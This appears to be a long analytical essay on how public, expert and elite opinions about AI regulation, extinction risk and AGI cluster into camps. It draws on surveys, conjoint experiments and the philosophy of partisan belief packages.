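In 2021, before ChatGPT, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues compared 3,524 American adults with 425 "experts" (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2022). The experts were students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most worked in computing, but only about 12% worked directly on AI, and few are likely to have shaped the public debate.

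On a five-point scale, the students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on whether the government should regulate it. The students strongly supported AI for medical diagnosis and were wary of AI weapons, while the public's average answers varied little between uses.

The researchers fitted their full statistical model only to the public because they had too few students. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more likely to support its use, but this expectation had little effect on their support for regulation. The model explained 20.1% of the variation in support for government regulation with this expectation included and 19.0% without it.

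In 2021, city dwellers and people with higher incomes were more in favour of both using AI and regulating it. Older and more conservative people were less in favour of both. Unlike accelerationists, members of the public who were enthusiastic about AI often did not oppose regulation.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more about regulation being too lax than about it going too far. The experts were mostly researchers and engineers, so the survey is weak evidence of what investors, officials or campaigners think.

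The newest of the three studies, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between packages of features. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Participants saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal had an aim (people's safety or technological innovation), an author (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Participants made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A computer set the features at random, so the other features were equally common among proposals with either aim. If participants chose proposals aimed at safety more often, the aim must have been the reason.

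Participants chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44%. They also preferred rules written by government to rules written by technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. Preferences varied by country. For example, Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms.

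Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether the effect of one feature depended on another, for instance whether people liked safety rules more when a government wrote them. In their main test, no two features interacted significantly. This isn't evidence against people holding packages, because opposing packages can cancel out in the averages. If half the participants wanted safety and government rules, and the other half wanted innovation and rules written by firms, the averages would show no preference for any feature or combination, even though everyone held a package.

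Comparing types of participant comes closer to measuring constraint. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety over innovation more strongly than others did, but they had much the same views on who should write the rules and at what level. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of these three views.

Lundgren and Tallberg define elites as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. They compared 1,632 elites with 6,446 people who had none of these three advantages. The elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The first difference fits the accelerationist package but the second does not, so these elites as a group don't resemble any of the camps.

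| Study | Elites | Where they differed most from the public | Where they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Computing master's students | Much more support for using AI | Government regulation |
| Pew | Authors and presenters at AI conferences | Much more optimism about AI's effects | Regulation may be too lax |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Well-paid professionals with high education | Less priority for safety, more for government control | National or international rules |

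All three comparisons are between averages, so they show that elites and the public often disagree about AI, but not that elites' opinions are more tightly connected to one another than the public's are.

### Loose opinions or noisy answers?

Even a study that did compare correlations could make the public look less consistent than it is, an objection political scientists have raised against Converse for decades. People misread survey questions, click carelessly, or waver between "agree" and "strongly agree", and this noise weakens the correlations between their answers.

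The size of the effect depends on the questions' reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. The correlation that a researcher observes is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B)

If two opinions truly correlate at 0.5 among both the public and elites, but the public answers each question with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation among the public is only 0.25. If elites answer the same questions with a reliability of 0.8, perhaps because they know the subject, their observed correlation is 0.4. Elites would then seem much more ideological, even though the two groups' opinions were equally connected.

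*The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) proposed averaging several questions on each subject so that the errors would partly cancel out. In American survey data, this made people's opinions look considerably more stable and more closely related. By the standard formula, averaging four questions that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a score with a reliability of 0.8, which raises the observed correlation in the example from 0.25 to 0.4.

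AI surveys contain noise, partly because some respondents don't pay attention. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question about news sources in which they told participants to ignore their real habits and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 39% failed to do so. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that their public sample paid less attention than their student sample. When they removed the least attentive quarter of all respondents, they kept 86% of the students but only 74% of the public.

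If the German questions about losing control and the EU law each had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation between them from 0.3 to 0.6, which is too strong to call loose.

Removing inattentive people hardly changed the findings of either study, and the students' views still varied more between uses of AI than the public's did. This only partly answers the objection, because the checks were on averages, which can change little under noise that would greatly weaken a correlation.

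A better reply is that the correction assumes people have real opinions behind their noisy answers. Someone who has never thought about AI weapons and picks an answer at random also lowers the question's reliability, and correcting for that would credit them with an opinion they don't have. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) studied decades of surveys from the United States and Britain. They found that people held stable views mainly when they knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their own party. They concluded that most of the instability was in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20–40% of Americans held stable views on many policy issues.

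Some errors also make opinions look more connected than they are. Many of Pauketat and colleagues' questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. People who tend to agree with any statement will say both that AI may harm them and that they support a ban, which raises the correlation between the two answers even if they have no settled view on either issue.

The objection means that we can't safely compare a correlation from a public opinion poll directly with one from a survey of experts, but it doesn't show that the two groups are equally consistent. Because AI is new to most people, a lack of real opinions probably explains more of the noise in their answers than it does on taxes or abortion, though nobody has measured how much.

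### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Most people don't follow arguments about AI, but many support a political party. If Democrats and Republicans took clearly opposite positions on AI, their supporters could adopt a whole set of views at once. The polls from autumn 2026 show partisan division on some AI questions but not all.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI (October) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
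| Consider AI's risks very serious (September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Republicans and Democrats differed by 13 points on regulation, according to Navigator Research, and by 24 on risk, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2023 showed the opposite pattern, with similar expectations of AI in both parties but a wide gap over what to do about it. In the Navigator poll, independents were less keen on regulation than Republicans were, whereas a simple partisan divide would put them between the two parties.

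Republican voters may be taking their view of AI risk from Trump, who calls it a hoax, but not their view of regulation. In the Politico poll, his voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries, including China. But the AP-NORC poll found concern about the speed of AI development in both parties, and 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

Voters also don't seem to have decided which party would handle AI better. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported on 15 September that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant one. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage.

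Each of these gaps was measured on a single date, so they don't show that partisan sorting is growing. Navigator Research found that overall support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, but support could have risen equally in both parties, leaving the gap unchanged.

The present gaps between the parties are also too small to create a package by themselves. Among equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 13-point gap on regulation means a correlation of about 0.14 between party and opinion, and a 24-point gap on risk means about 0.24. If party were the only thing connecting the two opinions, their correlation would be the product of those figures, about 0.03. For party alone to produce a correlation of 0.25, each gap would have to be about 50 points, with 75% of one party agreeing and 25% of the other, for example.

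## Why elite positions come in packages

Party loyalty is still too weak to tie the public's opinions about AI together. It can't have created the three camps either, because they formed before Democrats or Republicans had clear positions on AI. People in a camp might agree because they reason from the same premise, or because they have learned which positions go together. They might also be conforming to the views of friends and funders, siding with allies against rivals, or protecting their incomes. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each predicts something different.

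| Explanation | Where the camp's main premise settles nothing, members will | A person's positions will change when |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Disagree with each other | They change their mind about the premise |
| Knowledge | Agree once a standard answer is well known | They learn a new standard answer |
| Social ties | Agree with the people they work and socialise with | They move to a new circle |
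| Alliance | Side with allies and against rivals | Their allies or rivals change |
| Material interest | Favour whatever benefits them | Their income comes to depend on something else |

### One premise, many conclusions

Someone who thinks AI may become too powerful to control has a reason to fear extinction, want binding limits and worry about open weights. Bristow and colleagues call the likelihood of out-of-control AI "arguably one of the root differences" between the safety and ethics camps. They say this difference leads to further disagreements about how urgent the problem is, who should get research money and which laws would be proportionate. It also affects trust, since a person who considers rogue AI practically impossible has some reason to suspect the motives of an executive who keeps warning about it.

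The same reasoning works in reverse for accelerationists. If the risk is negligible, delaying AI leads to avoidable deaths and gains nothing. A programmer can reach that conclusion without holding any theory of thermodynamics or disliking effective altruists.

Differences inside the safety camp also suggest that its members reason from how likely they think extinction is. MIRI, which thinks it very likely, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, while Dario Amodei, whose estimate is far lower, wants audits and a speed limit on AI development. Their risk estimates can explain this difference in a way that loyalty to the camp can't. However, these are only two cases, and Amodei runs an AI company, which may also influence his position.

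Chip sales to China provide a better test of whether people reason from their camp's premises or copy its positions, because none of the camps' main premises settles the question. Accelerationists are split, the ethics camp has no clear view, and within the safety camp Anthropic wants to keep chips from China while MIRI's argument implies limits everywhere. We would expect this lack of agreement if people reason from premises. If they simply copied their camp, a standard answer on chips would be as easy to copy as one on regulation. However, members may feel less pressure to conform on chips because the subject matters less to their identity.

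Logic can't fully explain the packages. The clearest example is the ethics camp, where concern about discrimination usually comes with doubt that AGI is near. Finding that face recognition fails on dark-skinned people gives researchers no direct evidence about how far language models will improve. It does give them some indirect evidence, since people who keep finding that products fall short of their makers' claims may reasonably distrust the next claim. But that only supports caution about forecasts in general, and many in the camp dismiss AGI with more confidence than it justifies.

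Coppock and Green found that changing elites' opinions on one issue did not change their opinions on related issues. This is another reason not to overstate how much logic explains why elite positions come in packages, though nobody has tested whether the finding holds for AI professionals.

### Knowing what goes with what

People who follow a debate closely learn what each side is supposed to think. An AI professional knows that a "doomer" favours licensing and that someone with "e/acc" in their profile doesn't, and can adopt either set of views without working through the arguments. On this explanation, well-informed people's views should match the packages most closely, and a new issue should not belong to any package until somebody prominent takes a position on it.

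American politics offers good evidence for part of this. In the 2020 article *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi summarises research by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban. In the population as a whole, opinions on race and economics went together but had relatively little to do with opinions on religious issues such as abortion. Opinions on race and economics were much more closely tied to opinions on religious issues among white Americans in the top fifth for "human capital", roughly education and ability. That group had long used the words "liberal" and "conservative" to summarise its views.

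If opinions about AI work the same way, professionals will have tighter packages than the public even if they reason no better. But professionals also have more occasion to notice contradictions, so logic could explain a gap between the two groups equally well. Knowing which positions go together also can't explain why a package contains the positions it does, because somebody had to connect fear of extinction with opposition to open weights before anyone else could learn the connection.

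Joshi notes in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* that political knowledge seems to make biased reasoning worse. He focuses on beliefs that other people scrutinise but that carry almost no penalty for the holder if they are wrong. Views on extinction fit that description better than views on AGI timelines do. An investor who misjudges when AGI will arrive can lose a fortune, whereas nobody who wrongly dismisses extinction would be alive afterwards to face the consequences.

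Pressure to conform should therefore be stronger on extinction than on timelines. Accelerationists do agree that extinction is very unlikely, and they disagree about when AGI will arrive. But logic would again lead to the same pattern, because the case for speed requires a low risk of extinction but no particular date for AGI.

### Friends, funders and forums

Justen calls the camps tribes partly because each has its own events, funders, online forums and status hierarchy. Members may gain or lose invitations and jobs depending on whether they express the camp's views. This could produce agreement on unrelated issues.

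The links between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic show how dense these networks can be. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. His stake, which Justen values at more than $500 million, reportedly went into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025.

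People close to Open Philanthropy tend to see Anthropic as the cautious company that might prevent disaster, while people close to Yudkowsky, who has no ties to Anthropic, tend to see it as hypocritical. Social ties may explain the split, since both groups think that powerful AI is coming soon and could well end badly. But Yudkowsky's circle also gives much higher odds of disaster, and the higher the odds, the less one careful company can do about them. Shared beliefs can also lead to friendships and investments as well as result from them. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, may have invested in Anthropic because he already believed that a careful company would help.

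Bristow and colleagues trace the ethics camp to academic work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory, and science and technology studies, a field that examines how society shapes research. The safety camp grew out of control theory and a community devoted to preventing existential risk. The two have often had little contact. This separation may explain better than logic does why concern about discrimination goes with doubts about AGI. A scholar whose teachers and colleagues treat grand technical promises as bids for power will probably read forecasts of superintelligence that way too.

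The camps also have grievances. Ethics researchers complain that safety advocates have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues", and some have lost jobs for raising those concerns. Safety researchers complain of ridicule in place of arguments. After years of this, conceding a point to the other side would feel like betraying friends, even if the point were sound.

Belonging to a network doesn't determine anyone's views, though. Greg Brockman reportedly organised a reading group for LessWrong, the rationalist forum, while he worked at the payments company Stripe. He later co-founded OpenAI and helped fund Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. Money doesn't seem to guarantee agreement either. The safety camp has the richest funder of the three but also one of the most bitter internal quarrels, and the ethics camp is just as recognisable as a camp despite struggling for funding.

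When people do follow their colleagues, they may be trying to get things right, not just to fit in. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) defends this possibility. People judge a source by how likely it is to know the answer and how likely it is to deceive them. Someone who shares their values is less likely to mislead them and more likely to recommend a policy they would choose if they studied the subject. A safety researcher who knows nothing about chip factories could therefore adopt Anthropic's view of export controls in good faith.

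Experiments can't easily separate the two motives. In one that the article describes, participants were more willing to call a scientist an expert if the scientist agreed with their cultural group, even though all the scientists were equally qualified. Someone who wanted approval or who honestly thought their group was usually right would do this. In another, people preferred to defer to members of their own party even about how to classify unfamiliar shapes. The article suggests that they thought people who shared their values were less likely to deceive them. This explanation is possible but strained, since nobody had an obvious reason to lie about shapes.

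Agreement is weaker evidence when people defer to others, whatever their motive for deferring. If a hundred safety researchers support export controls because they trust the same two analysts, their agreement provides about as much evidence as the two analysts' opinions.

### Allies and rivals

In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2024) propose that political belief systems come from alliances rather than from abstract values such as equality or authority. People pick allies who resemble them, are useful to them or share their enemies. They then defend those allies with whatever arguments are available, excusing their offences and exaggerating their grievances. These arguments appeal to different moral principles on different occasions, so a belief system can contradict itself and still help people defend their allies.

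The Tech Right's position on state law looks like an example. Its members object when federal officials tell companies what to do, but they want the federal government to bar states from passing certain AI laws. Alliance theory explains this easily, because the companies are allies and the state regulators are rivals. But a preference for less regulation also explains it, and most examples from the AI debate have the same weakness.

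In *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, the psychologists Brandt and Cassario used a 2016 survey of American voters to try to compare values and alliances as explanations for why the two parties' supporters dislike different groups. For each of 16 groups, including feminists, Muslims and the police, they measured how much more one party's supporters disliked the group than the other's did. They then tried to predict this difference from how conservative people thought the group was, as a measure of values, and from the group's vote share for Donald Trump, as a measure of alliance.

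The two predictors did about equally well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81, but they were wrong about different groups. People thought of Muslims as fairly conservative, but Muslims mostly voted for Democrats, and Republicans disliked them more than Democrats did. Alliance rather than values explains that difference. Voting was a poor predictor of how people felt about feminists and trade unionists. When Brandt and Cassario used both predictors together, each improved the prediction. They stress that such data can't show whether people choose allies who share their values or adopt values that suit their allies.

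In *Into the Intro*, the opening of his book on American ideologies, the political scientist Hans Noel (2014) argues that writers combine policies into packages and that political parties adopt them later. In 1909 Herbert Croly argued that a strong central government could help the disadvantaged. Neither party accepted this at the time, and many champions of farmers and workers believed that government intervention usually helped business owners. In 1951 William F. Buckley defended free markets and religious faith together, also without either party's full support. Democrats now agree with Croly and Republicans with Buckley.

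Noel's *Listening to the Coalition Merchants* measures this process by coding the positions that writers took in magazine and newspaper opinion pieces from 1830 to 1990. By the 1950s the writers had divided into liberals and conservatives, but Congress had not. Noel's *Ideology Reshaping Party* shows that members of the House in 1949 and 1950 fell into three voting blocs: Republicans, Northern Democrats and Southern Democrats. A vote to choose the Speaker split the House exactly by party, but the 1965 vote to create Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, divided both parties. Over the following decades the parties rearranged themselves to match the writers. According to Econlib's (2011) summary of Noel's data, sympathy for black Americans became linked with left-wing economics in 1950 among writers and in 1970 or later in Congress.

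Noel reverses part of alliance theory, though people often cite him in support of it. Pinsof and colleagues argue that alliances form first and beliefs then justify them, whereas in Noel's history writers first connect the beliefs into a package, and politicians then use it to identify their allies.

The AI camps fit Noel's order of events. Yudkowsky, "Stochastic Parrots" and Andreessen had all set out their positions in writing before either party had a settled position on AI. Much of Andreessen's 2023 programme became federal policy in 2025, whereas the process in Noel's example took twenty years or more. One reason is that the accelerationists had their own people in and around the White House, so they didn't have to wait for politicians to read them.

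Alliance theory may explain the origin of e/acc better. Critics often claim that e/acc members simply adopted the opposite of their opponents' opinions, and that many were hostile to left-leaning campaigners before they had thought much about AI. The founders did bond by mocking effective altruists, and the group's policies are nearly the opposite of the safety camp's.

Opposition to the safety camp explains e/acc's tone and choice of targets better than it explains the movement's beliefs. The founders of e/acc insist, as the safety camp does, that machines will surpass us, which they would have denied if they were merely contradicting that camp. They also kept the transhumanism of the old Extropian mailing list, but they reversed the safety camp's verdict on whether the outcome would be good. Anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely also has sufficient reason to want faster AI development,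 even without an enemy to oppose.

The relationship between the safety and ethics camps is harder to explain with alliance theory. They have the same opponents, and Bristow and colleagues list much common ground between them, including support for many of the same policies. If an enemy's enemy is a friend, they should have become allies years ago. Both opposed the ban on state AI laws, but they still accuse each other of bad faith.

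According to Justen, the safety camp added job losses, child safety and the concentration of power to its concerns as it grew after 2023. One would expect this of a group looking for allies, although better AI has also made job losses a more pressing worry. The ethics camp has not moved towards the safety camp's view of extinction in return.

### Following the money

People can also hold a set of views because all of them are good for business. Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain why it supports both open weights and chip sales to China. The best-known version of this explanation is the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Justen reports that accelerationists make this charge against Anthropic in particular.

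Regulation can help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals more. If a law costs every company $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on complying, while one with $20 million spends half. The large company may gain more from its rivals' difficulties than it loses to the cost of complying.

California's safety bill, SB 1047, was a reasonable test of the charge that big AI companies want regulation in order to burden smaller rivals. A law meant to do that would have to apply to those rivals, but SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models. Most of the big companies opposed it or held back, behaving as if they disliked regulation rather than hoped to capture it. Some have since asked for a single federal law that would free them from stricter state laws, which is a more plausible case of companies shaping rules to suit themselves.

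Financial interest explains the positions of companies better than those of camps. Companies that sell different things want different laws, which is why Carvão and colleagues found Anthropic, Meta and Intel each spread across several of the study's categories. Financial interest also explains little about the views of people without a financial stake. In Field's survey, academics and industry staff gave similar answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. If income drove these opinions, their answers should have differed more. However, the academics may be less independent of industry than they look, since 71% of people who earn doctorates in AI now go into industry, according to Justen.

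Money can also influence who gets heard without changing anyone's mind. Andreessen may have believed in unregulated technology since he was a student, but investors who believed otherwise would have had less reason to spend $25 million on elections.

### People who changed their minds or their jobs

People who switch sides provide some of the best evidence, because their cases show what changed first. Yudkowsky gave up on racing to the Singularity in the early 2000s. His friends were then enthusiasts for superhuman AI and his institute existed to build it, so his social ties and his livelihood both favoured keeping his position. By his own account, he changed his mind because he reconsidered the danger. His views on speed changed too, but he still hoped that humanity would eventually outgrow its biology. Only the beliefs that depended on the danger changed, as we would expect if logic linked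 them. However, he gave this account several years later, and people tend to remember their conversions as more rational than they were.

Karnofsky criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and was directing money to AI safety by 2016. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a stake in the company can't explain his change of mind, but his friends' influence might. Justen writes that many leading effective altruists came to take AI catastrophe seriously over the same period. An outsider can't easily tell whether a group of friends persuaded each other with arguments or followed a fashion.

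Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His case suggests that employers influence what people say in public, which makes it harder to infer the beliefs of company staff from their statements. Yann LeCun, however, kept saying the same things about extinction and regulation after he left Meta. Mark Zuckerberg became more cautious about open weights while still running Meta, as he turned the company towards superintelligence.

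In these cases, people who changed their minds about the danger also changed their minds about policy, and LeCun's change of employer made no visible difference to his positions. This favours logic over interest as the explanation, but a handful of famous people is a very poor sample. Ordinary American voters seem to behave differently. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* cites Matthew Levendusky's study of cases in which a person's position on an issue no longer matched their party. The person changed position to suit the party in 53% of cases and changed party to suit the position in only 28%. Nobody has collected such figures for AI professionals.

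### Have famous spokespeople made the packages look tighter?

Most of what people know about the camps comes from their best-known members. Journalists looking for a debate invite people like Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who disagree about nearly everything. This could make opinions in the field look more tightly connected than they are.

Suppose two camps of equal size answer two questions, one about regulation and one about extinction. One camp averages 1 on both questions and the other averages −1. Within each camp, the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1 and the two answers are unrelated, so how strongly a member feels about regulation doesn't help predict how strongly they feel about extinction. If a researcher pools the camps, each answer has a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within the camps and 1 from the distance between them. The covariance is 1,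 all of it from the distance between the camps. The correlation is therefore 0.5, even though the two answers are unrelated within each camp.

If the camps' averages are *d* standard deviations from the centre, the correlation is

*d*² / (1 + *d*²)

which gives 0.2 at half a standard deviation and 0.8 at two. A study that picks the most outspoken members of each camp raises *d* and so raises the correlation.

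Leaving out people who belong to no camp has a similar effect. Suppose the two camps make up a fifth of the profession, and the other four fifths average 0, with the same spread of unrelated answers. Across the whole profession, the covariance falls to 0.2 and the variance to 1.2, so the correlation is about 0.17, compared with the 0.5 a researcher would find by interviewing only camp members.

Journalists may also avoid people whose views are hard to summarise. If two yes-or-no opinions were unrelated and evenly split, half of all experts would side with one camp on the first question and a different camp on the second. If journalists ignored half of these experts, the two opinions would have a correlation of 0.33 among the experts who appeared in the news.

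Field's survey gives this account some support. It included ordinary researchers as well as committed ones, and it found many who combined beliefs from opposing clusters, which few prominent figures in the debate do.

Even if the correlation comes from pooling the camps, knowing someone's camp makes their views easier to guess. But camp membership, rather than members' own reasoning, would then link the opinions. Researchers could check by measuring correlations inside each camp. If members reason from a shared premise, those who hold it most firmly should also want the strongest policies, as the contrast between MIRI and Amodei suggests. If members have simply adopted the camp's list of positions, correlations inside the camp should be close to zero.

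### Is a full package a reason for self-doubt?

Joshi argues that people who hold every position on their side's list should be less confident in those positions. He starts with a survey of 406 Americans on nine issues, including abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and carbon taxes. Their answers were clearly correlated. For example, the correlation between seeing illegal immigration as a serious problem and supporting gun control was −0.385. A single component explained 44.2% of the variation, about as much as if every pair of issues correlated at 0.37.

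Joshi considers most of these issues logically unrelated. If one side is right about all of them, the other must be wrong about all of them, and ignorance can't explain that. In a hard physics quiz, physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while everyone else's would scatter. People guessing at nine yes-or-no questions would get all nine wrong only once in 512 attempts. A large group that is reliably wrong about unrelated matters would have to be "anti-reliable", or drawn towards falsehood, and it is hard to see what would make people like that. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* agrees that such people are extremely rare. Joshi thinks it more likely that both sides formed their views in ways that have little to do with truth.

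He considers several replies. One side might be less intelligent, but he finds no large difference between them, and lower intelligence should make a side's answers random rather than consistently wrong. One side might distrust experts, but American conservatives and liberals both reject experts, on different subjects. The reply he finds most promising is that the sides have different moral instincts. A liberal might argue that loyalty, respect for authority and a sense of sanctity lead conservatives to the wrong answer on every issue where the parties differ. Conservatives could answer that liberals are missing something important, and each side would then have to defend its own instincts.

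Brian Hedden, another philosopher, thinks the argument gets the evidence backwards. In *The Rational Partisan*, he imagines a large population answering a set of unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some people think for themselves and have a better than even chance of being right on each question. The rest pick an opinion leader at random and copy all of that leader's answers. The independent thinkers will make different mistakes, so the most common set of answers among them will be the fully correct one. The followers will form clusters around their leaders. The truth therefore almost certainly has a cluster around it, and finding yourself in a cluster should make you more confident that you are right about everything.

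Someone with a 60% chance of being right on each of ten questions has only a 0.6% chance of being right on all ten. If they learn that they are at the core of one of two clusters, that chance rises to about 50%. But Hedden accepts that, without other evidence, their confidence on each question the clusters dispute should fall to about 50%. So he largely agrees with Joshi about the disputed parts of the package, but disagrees with him about the package as a whole.

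Hedden's model also requires many independent thinkers who do at least slightly better than chance. That is a fair assumption about the minimum wage, on which there are decades of data, but it is less secure for superintelligence, which nobody has observed. It is possible that nobody does better than chance on questions about superintelligence.

The problem Joshi describes is less serious for the AI camps than for American parties, because many of the camps' views are logically related. He accepts that one basic mistake can produce many others, as when an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity miscalculates a whole landing. He also exempts libertarians and Marxists from his argument because their views may follow from a core principle. MIRI's views on extinction, regulation and open weights are connected in a similar way. If MIRI is wrong about whether people can control AI,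 it will be wrong about much else, but the first mistake would explain the others without assuming that its staff are drawn to falsehood.

The three camps differ on whether extinction should be a priority, whether lax regulation is the greater danger and whether AGI is near. Any two of them disagree on two of these questions and agree on the third. If one camp is right about all three, each of the others is wrong about two. Someone guessing at random would get at least two wrong half the time.

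The mistakes would often be related too. If the safety camp is right, the accelerationists have underestimated how hard AI is to control, and that one error explains their views on both extinction and regulation. The ethics camp would have underestimated what AI can do, which would explain its views on both AGI and extinction. The accelerationists and the ethics camp have a slightly harder time explaining each other's views, because they disagree about both regulation and AGI, and a mistake about one doesn't obviously lead to a mistake about the other.

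Hedden's rule for disputed questions is that, without other evidence, confidence in an answer should roughly equal the share of clusters that accept it. This is awkward for the three camps, because each disagrees with the other two on one of the three questions. Its members should be about 67% confident in the two answers they share with another camp and only 33% confident in the one that makes them distinctive. Members of the safety camp, for example, would have to think that extinction probably should not be a priority. Hedden doesn't expect anyone to keep these figures, because the arguments and facts about AI are evidence too, but that evidence would have to be strong enough to raise a camp's confidence in its distinctive answer from 33%.

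Joshi's doubt applies most strongly to positions that people picked up from their camp and that the camp's premise doesn't support. For a safety researcher, these might include a view on chip sales to China, and for an ethics researcher, a conviction that AGI is decades away. Hedden's useful check is to ask whether you worked a belief out yourself or took it from someone you follow. People aren't very good at answering that honestly, so it may help to ask whether you held the view before you joined the camp, and whether you could explain it to a sceptic without mentioning who else holds it.

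When a view fails the check, Joshi recommends holding it less confidently or reading the other side's best arguments. He warns against picking a few beliefs to reverse for balance, which he compares to reading tea leaves. An accelerationist who supported export controls merely to look independent would be no more reliable than before.
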